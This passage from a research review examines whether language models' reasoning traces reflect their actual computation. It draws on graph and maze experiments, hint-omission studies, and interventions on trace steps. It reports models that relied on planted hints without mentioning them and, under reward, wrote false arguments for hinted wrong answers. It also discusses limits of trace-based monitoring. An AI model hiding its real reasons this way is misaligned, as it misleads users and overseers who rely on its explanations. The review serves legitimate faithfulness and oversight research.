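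Coconut also hardly needed its thoughts on this task, since removing them lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. In a patching test, the researchers fed the models a different problem and then restored the original activity at selected positions. Restoring it at the prompt largely brought back the original answer, while restoring it at the thoughts did almost nothing. The thoughts mattered more on school arithmetic, where removing them cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

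A model that does well without its thoughts may still use them when they are present, because it can have more than one way to reach an answer. When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified certain directions in Coconut's thoughts, some answers on the graph task changed, and they changed more often than when random directions were amplified. The thoughts were therefore connected to the output, but this doesn't show that they carried out a breadth-first search.

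A network can show a pattern that matches an algorithm without running that algorithm, because something else may produce the same pattern. The strongest evidence for spectral line navigation inside the network is that it places nearby edges close together, but a network that only tracked which edges share a node might do that too. Brinkmann and colleagues' account is better supported because they predicted which internal changes should not affect the answer and then made those changes.

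Attention patterns have the same weakness. On graphs with three or more arms, Xu and colleagues' successful small transformers focused on the edges between the goal and the start, which suggests a backward search. On graphs with two arms, the network solved the task but divided its attention about equally between the arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that it followed one arm forwards and chose the other if the goal was not there.

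### Why the circuits say little about full search traces

Nearly all of these networks output only a path or a single node. Their circuits show how a network can find a path, but not whether a written search with dead ends describes what the network did. Saparov and colleagues trained networks on depth-first steps, but the circuits they describe come from networks that output a single node. For the A\* networks in the maze experiments, researchers have checked thousands of traces but have not described the circuits that produced them.

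The written steps should closely match the computation in a one-layer transformer, because it has little room to search further ahead than it writes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that such transformers can learn to write the path from a goal node in a tree back to the root. They can also learn a two-stage task that produces the path from root to goal, with some attention heads following the edges and others keeping track of the stage.

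The small tree suggests how to test a deeper network. Suppose the network has learned to write depth-first searches and is about to write S→A, the start of the detour to C. Researchers could check whether the last position already holds the chain G, D, B. If it does, they could replace the chain with one from a tree in which the goal lies beyond A. If the network then wrote the same search but gave a different final path, its answer would not have come from the search.

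Saparov and colleagues' method is difficult to apply to mazes because the traces are long. It tests every attention weight, and the number of weights grows with the square of the text's length. Their prompts had 128 tokens, so a maze trace of 4,000 tokens would have about 1,000 times as many weights in each layer. Their three-layer depth-first networks work on much shorter sequences and would be a more practical place to start.

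## Whether the findings hold for large pretrained models

Large language models learn from large amounts of human writing before they learn to write long traces. Korbak and colleagues expect this to keep the words in those traces close to their ordinary meaning. This early training also makes unfaithful traces harder to recognise, because a model that has seen many worked solutions can imitate their style.

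Researchers also can't use most of the tools that graph tasks provide, because ordinary prose has no fixed grammar that a program could check and outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. As Kambhampati and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw traces of their leading models, so most experiments on traces use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can still change the prompt or the trace and see what happens to the answer, or examine the model's internal activity.

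### Influences that the trace leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models mention hints that affect their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or fake metadata containing an answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including one presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

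In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

Graph prompts normally contain no hints, so the maze experiments don't test this directly. The nearest parallel is the iGSM network, which mostly identifies the quantities it needs before it writes anything and then writes only the calculation. Both kinds of trace leave out how the model chose what to calculate or which answer to argue for. But the iGSM calculation usually leads to the answer, while an argument for a hinted answer can give a false reason for it.

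The 25% figure doesn't measure how much of a trace is accurate. A trace that omits the hint might still describe how the model weighed the options, with the hint deciding a close call. Anthropic also acknowledges that the questions may have been too easy to require a trace. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

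Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to write a historical timeline from a prompt in which Wilson was not neutral. In 27 of 30 samples, the model planned the geopolitics in its trace but didn't mention how the timeline would portray Wilson. In the other three, it called him neutral without mentioning that this contradicted the prompt. Most of these traces contain no false reason for what the model wrote, but a reader could not have predicted it from them.

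*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint at the start of the trace instead, so that the model continues as if it had written the hint itself. When the answer changed in line with the hint, the researchers asked the model to explain its answer. As the title indicates, models tend not to acknowledge the hint's influence. A model's later explanation can therefore be wrong even when the trace did affect the answer.

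### Opposite questions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions across 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". They asked 15 models each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind.

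In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. The study shows a trace for each question, and each looks reasonable by itself. The first is based on the hemispheres the places are in, and the second on the claim that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

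The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Claude did very well on this test but poorly on the hint test. These results are compatible because a model that has learned both latitudes will answer both questions correctly, whatever its trace contains.

The contradictions may have more than one cause. Probes showed that the lean towards "yes" or "no" was partly present in the model's internal activity before the trace began, which suggests that some traces justify an answer the model already favoured. Arcuschin and colleagues also consider whether the wording of a question changes which facts the model recalls. If so, the trace could accurately describe a calculation from incorrect facts.

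The test resembles the experiment in which Puduppully and colleagues asked iGSM networks a new question about the same text. The networks' tendency to solve for the original quantity appeared only when the question changed.

### What models do with an altered step

A close equivalent of writing "D dead end" into the small graph's trace has been tested on large models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems that every model could solve. They cut each model's own trace at five points and altered the last remaining step, then let the model continue eight times. The alterations included a wrong calculation, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a trace on another subject. In most settings, the models still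 gave the right answer at least five times out of eight on nearly every problem.

The opening of an unrelated trace is a little like the swapped traces in the maze experiments. A maze network trained on swapped traces can continue the wrong trace to the end and still give a correct path. But the reasoning models typically followed the unrelated text for a few steps, wrote something like "Wait, I think I went a bit off track", and returned to the problem.

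This recovery doesn't show that the models ignore their traces, because a forward searcher that looks up D again in the edge list would recover the same way. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) adds that long traces are repetitive, so a model can often recover the content of an altered step from other steps.

When another model paraphrased the trace so far, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. Paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt, which made up about 15% of sentences in ordinary traces, and the models then continued in the more confident style. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening early in the trace raised the models' recovery rate by about 20 percentage points, but it hardly helped after a wrong calculation.

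Small models can be much more vulnerable than large ones to errors in a chain of thought. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem. When it contained a wrong equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, the small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and larger models lost much less. Irrelevant additions that left the solution correct reduced accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models. The models were continuing solutions they had not written, which may have made the errors harder to recover from.

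The last line of a trace can also distort these tests. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that, in models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, a final sentence such as "The answer is X" can influence the answer independently of the reasoning before it. A researcher who corrupts the last few lines may therefore conclude that the late reasoning matters when the model is only copying the stated answer. A maze network could copy in a similar way, because a completed A\* trace contains the whole path.

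### Dependence near the limit of a model's ability

Jia and Mu avoided the copied last line by cutting the trace right after the step they altered. They used problems that Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace. In school mathematics problems they changed a number or an operation, and in the other tests they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

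The table compares each model's ordinary accuracy with how often it gave a wrong answer after the alteration. "R1-distilled" is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. All figures are percentages.

| Problems | Gemma, ordinary accuracy | Gemma, wrong after alteration | Llama, ordinary accuracy | Llama, wrong after alteration | R1-distilled, ordinary accuracy | R1-distilled, wrong after alteration |
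|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 12.4 | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 2.7 |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 65.5 | 20.2 | 16.8 |

Gemma's and Llama's answers depended more on the written step in tasks where the model was less accurate. Jia and Mu checked whether the different kinds of alteration could explain this. False claims in school mathematics led Gemma to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in hard multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5%. The exam questions all have the same format and were altered in the same way, but the rate still ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu regard this range as their cleanest evidence.

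The arithmetic result fits the theory of graph tasks, in which only long calculations have to be carried out in the trace. It also fits the modular arithmetic experiments of Wang, Alazali and Zhong, in which harder prompts made networks less likely to skip the written step.

The exam results need a different explanation, at least in part, because recalling a fact doesn't take a long chain of calculations. A model that is unsure of the fact may accept a confident statement in its own text, so its answer would depend on the trace even though the question didn't require one. The kind of alteration also matters more than Jia and Mu suggest in their summary. They attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty, but on multistep arithmetic, false claims led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for changed numbers.

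Jia and Mu give several other reasons for caution. They measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so they can't separate hard problems from weak models. They kept only problems that the model had first answered correctly, which excluded more of the hard ones than the easy ones. They tested no model above 9 billion parameters. Their scoring also overcounted errors on the hard reasoning tasks. In a random sample, human annotators put the error rate at 24% instead of 44%, which was still above the 15% they found for exam questions and the 0% for school mathematics.

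Another weakness is that a language model classified whether the models that recovered had silently ignored the alteration or corrected it, and the results depended heavily on its instructions. The share of recoveries classified as silent ranged from 4% to 89%. The rate of wrong answers didn't depend on the instructions.

The R1-distilled model didn't follow the pattern and went wrong much less often overall. Jia and Mu attribute this partly to the model checking its work, which is consistent with the recoveries von Recum and colleagues saw in other reasoning models. Jia and Mu also had to filter out the model's shorter traces, which changed the mix of problems.

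*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds a related difference between tasks in the later steps of a trace. The study flags steps that seem to come after the model has settled on its answer and tests whether cutting the trace there matters less than cutting it elsewhere. Cutting at the flagged steps mattered less on several tasks with simple answers, including ProsQA, which states the edges of a graph as sentences. It mattered no less on competition mathematics and difficult science questions.

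A model can depend more on its trace without the trace being more complete. Anthropic found that models were less likely to mention a hint when the question was harder. On a harder question, a model may rely more on its trace and also more on a hint that the trace leaves out.

### Cutting the trace short

Some studies remove the end of a trace instead of altering a step. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer stops changing after some point, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the rest. According to the study, however, the later sentences may still be faithful.

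Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* to 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on school and competition mathematics. For each trace, they found the shortest opening part after which the model answered correctly when forced to stop there. Between 61% and 93% of the steps came after that point, depending on the model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the first step was enough for at least half of the traces.

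These figures can mislead because the shortest trace they tested had one step. A model that could have answered without any trace would appear to need only that first step. The percentages therefore combine traces whose early steps helped the model reach its answer with traces that may not have helped at all. Traces that don't help are a realistic possibility, since the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved nearly every Wilson maze without one.

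*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) deals with this problem by excluding traces on questions the model can already answer correctly without a chain of thought. It then labels each sentence in the remaining traces by whether the model, if stopped there, would have no confident answer, a confident answer that it later changes, or its final answer.

Difficulty matters here too. The share of unneeded steps fell by between 10 and 27 percentage points from the easiest competition problems to the hardest, where it was still between 46% and 85%. Zhai and colleagues attribute the unneeded steps to training that rewards correct answers without penalising length, and so does not discourage the model from continuing. The small networks of Alberghi and colleagues wrote unneeded steps because their training traces contained them. In both cases, the length of a trace does not show how much work the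 problem required.

Experiments on problems at the edge of a model's ability give a better picture of what the content of a trace contributes. In Apple's Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, the "potential" of a partial trace is the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there:

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}; x) = P(y = y^* \mid c_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $c_{<t}$ is the trace up to token $t$, $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ is the correct answer. The researchers estimated the potential by having the model finish each partial trace 128 times. On hard competition problems, the potential often rose sharply after a key idea, such as noticing a symmetry, and fell after a false start. Some rises followed steps that looked trivial to a human reader.

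In 20% of correct traces from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the potential stayed near zero until the end. Bachmann and colleagues connect this pattern with guessing, and in some of these traces the model wrote that it was guessing. Like the correct paths that followed invalid maze searches, these answers are not evidence that the steps before them were sound. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had no such cases.

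The researchers also gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's trace. As little as 20% of the trace helped them solve problems they had previously failed, even when the trace came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the weaker model was the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These traces must contain something both models can use, because a code that only one model could interpret would not help a model from another company. Swapped maze traces, by contrast, contain no information about the problem being solved.

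Von Recum and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. A weak model recovered from alterations about two percentage points more often when it continued a stronger model's trace. But they used problems that the weak model could already solve, so the stronger model's trace could not help much.

Making answers depend more on traces is not a reliable way to make the traces faithful. *CRoS* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for changing its answer after researchers shorten its trace can lead it to put less useful information in the trace and guess more, which makes its answers less stable. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted errors teaches the model to correct itself less.

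### Comparing the text with internal activity

The trigonometry case that Barez and colleagues describe is the clearest example of a large model's trace reversing the order of its computation. Researchers found it by identifying which internal components influenced the output, which is hard to do for long traces.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on many short steps. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with components that are easier to interpret and mapped how these influenced each written step. A classifier then used the structure of the map to predict whether the step was wrong. On synthetic arithmetic, it rated a wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a right one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 70%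 and 63%. They also corrected some faulty reasoning by changing individual components. These results concern whether a step is correct, but a wrong step can still faithfully reflect the model's computation.

Two other methods are meant to test faithfulness itself. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds one graph from the internal influences behind each sentence and another to represent the written trace. It flags the trace if the two graphs differ too much. The graph for the written trace also comes from the model's activity as it processes the sentences, so the method compares two summaries of internal activity and doesn't directly check a sentence's content against what the model computed.

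*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. It uses the Jacobian lens to find which words the activity at each layer makes the model more likely to write later. In traces labelled faithful, words related to the question remained prominent and words about checking increased towards the end. In traces labelled unfaithful, words about explaining and reporting dominated.

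A classifier based on these patterns had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.75 with one model and 0.74 with another, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It did better than a language model given only the trace. But the classifier was trained on existing labels, and according to Shen and colleagues, the labels in one of the main benchmarks are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness. Its accuracy therefore measures agreement with those labels, which may miss unfaithful traces that show no such signs.

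Interventions like those of Brinkmann and colleagues on their small path-finding network would be stronger evidence, but Jia and Mu show that these can be much harder in a larger model. Their probes used Gemma's internal activity to predict, with 86% accuracy, whether it would follow an altered step to a wrong answer. But when Jia and Mu pushed the activity in the directions the probes had found, at most 14 of 57 such cases changed.

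### The dispute over what traces are

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve answers, but they argue that nobody should read them as thoughts. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the answer, so a trace has to make a right answer more likely and doesn't have to make sense. They express this idea as a condition on the text $PA$ that the model adds to a task $T$:

$$P(\text{solves } T \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solves } T \mid T)$$

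Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "aha" may be imitations of human writing, and that any resemblance to reasoning may be accidental. They add that DeepSeek lowered R1's accuracy by trying to make its traces more readable. They also warn that readable traces can do harm. In their study with human participants, showing a trace made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati describes what the models do as "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. Swapped maze traces and filler tokens both work, which supports the claim that text can be useful without being meaningful. But swapped traces fail on iGSM arithmetic, so this claim can't explain every benefit of a trace.

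Kambhampati also says that describing each step before giving a solution should be much harder for a model than guessing the solution. The graph and arithmetic experiments show that this isn't generally true. On iGSM problems with 15 operations, a network that wrote out its steps was almost always right, while one that answered directly was usually wrong. Predicting each small step was far easier than predicting the final result directly.

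The argument about "aha" is also only partly convincing. Kambhampati and colleagues note that one forward pass differs from the next only by the added token, so the word can't reflect a sudden change in some lasting inner state. But the experiments with "Wait" show that a single word can change what a model does next, roughly as a reader would expect, even though they don't show that anything like a realisation came before it.

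Other researchers think that critics make too much of omissions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in the title of a 2025 post that traces "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026). A trace that omits a hint can still contain calculations that the model could not have done without writing them out. Someone monitoring a model for a complicated harmful plan may not need to know everything that influenced the model, as long as the plan is too long for it to work out without writing.

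The theory of reachability supports the second half of this argument, since a model can't solve reachability on a large enough graph in one forward pass. The theory doesn't establish whether the text the model needs to write will be readable. Partial traces transfer between models, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from mathematics problems and from models with no incentive to hide their reasoning.

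Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the model behind a 2026 proof that solved the unit distance problem in geometry reasons "like a human would" and didn't rely on a proof-checking program. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an earlier puzzle study from Apple, had reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck called its results "wrong" and said they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, which models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. His objection doesn't apply to the maze experiments, which trained small networks from scratch to study traces, not to find the limits of commercial models.

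Bubeck's best evidence is that current models solve problems far beyond what earlier ones could do. A long original proof is hard to explain as a guess with steps added afterward, and newer models may write valid steps on problems where older ones failed to. In the iGSM experiments, traces were almost always valid within the training range and much less reliable beyond it, so training on a wider range of problems could greatly extend the range where traces are reliable.

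But a correct solution doesn't show that the model found the steps in the order it wrote them. Brinkmann and colleagues' network wrote correct paths from start to goal, but it chose each node by working back from the goal. Bubeck told Quanta that OpenAI had released the chain of thought for the proof, but the published version was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Outsiders can't compare it with the raw trace, let alone with the model's computation.

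Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta that reinforcement learning might encourage faithful traces, but that the chances were "not very high". In contrast, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* suggests that reasoning models may mention cues more often because their training uses rewards based on fixed rules.

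Anthropic's hint experiments offer some support for both. When the researchers rewarded an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for solving hard mathematics and coding problems, it mentioned hints more often at first, with relative gains of 63% on one test and 41% on another. The gains then stopped, and even after much more training it mentioned hints only 28% of the time on one test and 20% on the other.

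The maze experiments suggest why the effect might depend on the task. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the share of correct answers that had valid traces on mazes with many routes, but not on mazes with only one direct route. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that rewarding answers alone can teach a simplified network to write out the steps it needs. Such rewards may therefore favour valid traces when a faulty trace would usually lead to a wrong answer. With a hint, however, the model can reach the rewarded answer without writing down what led it there.
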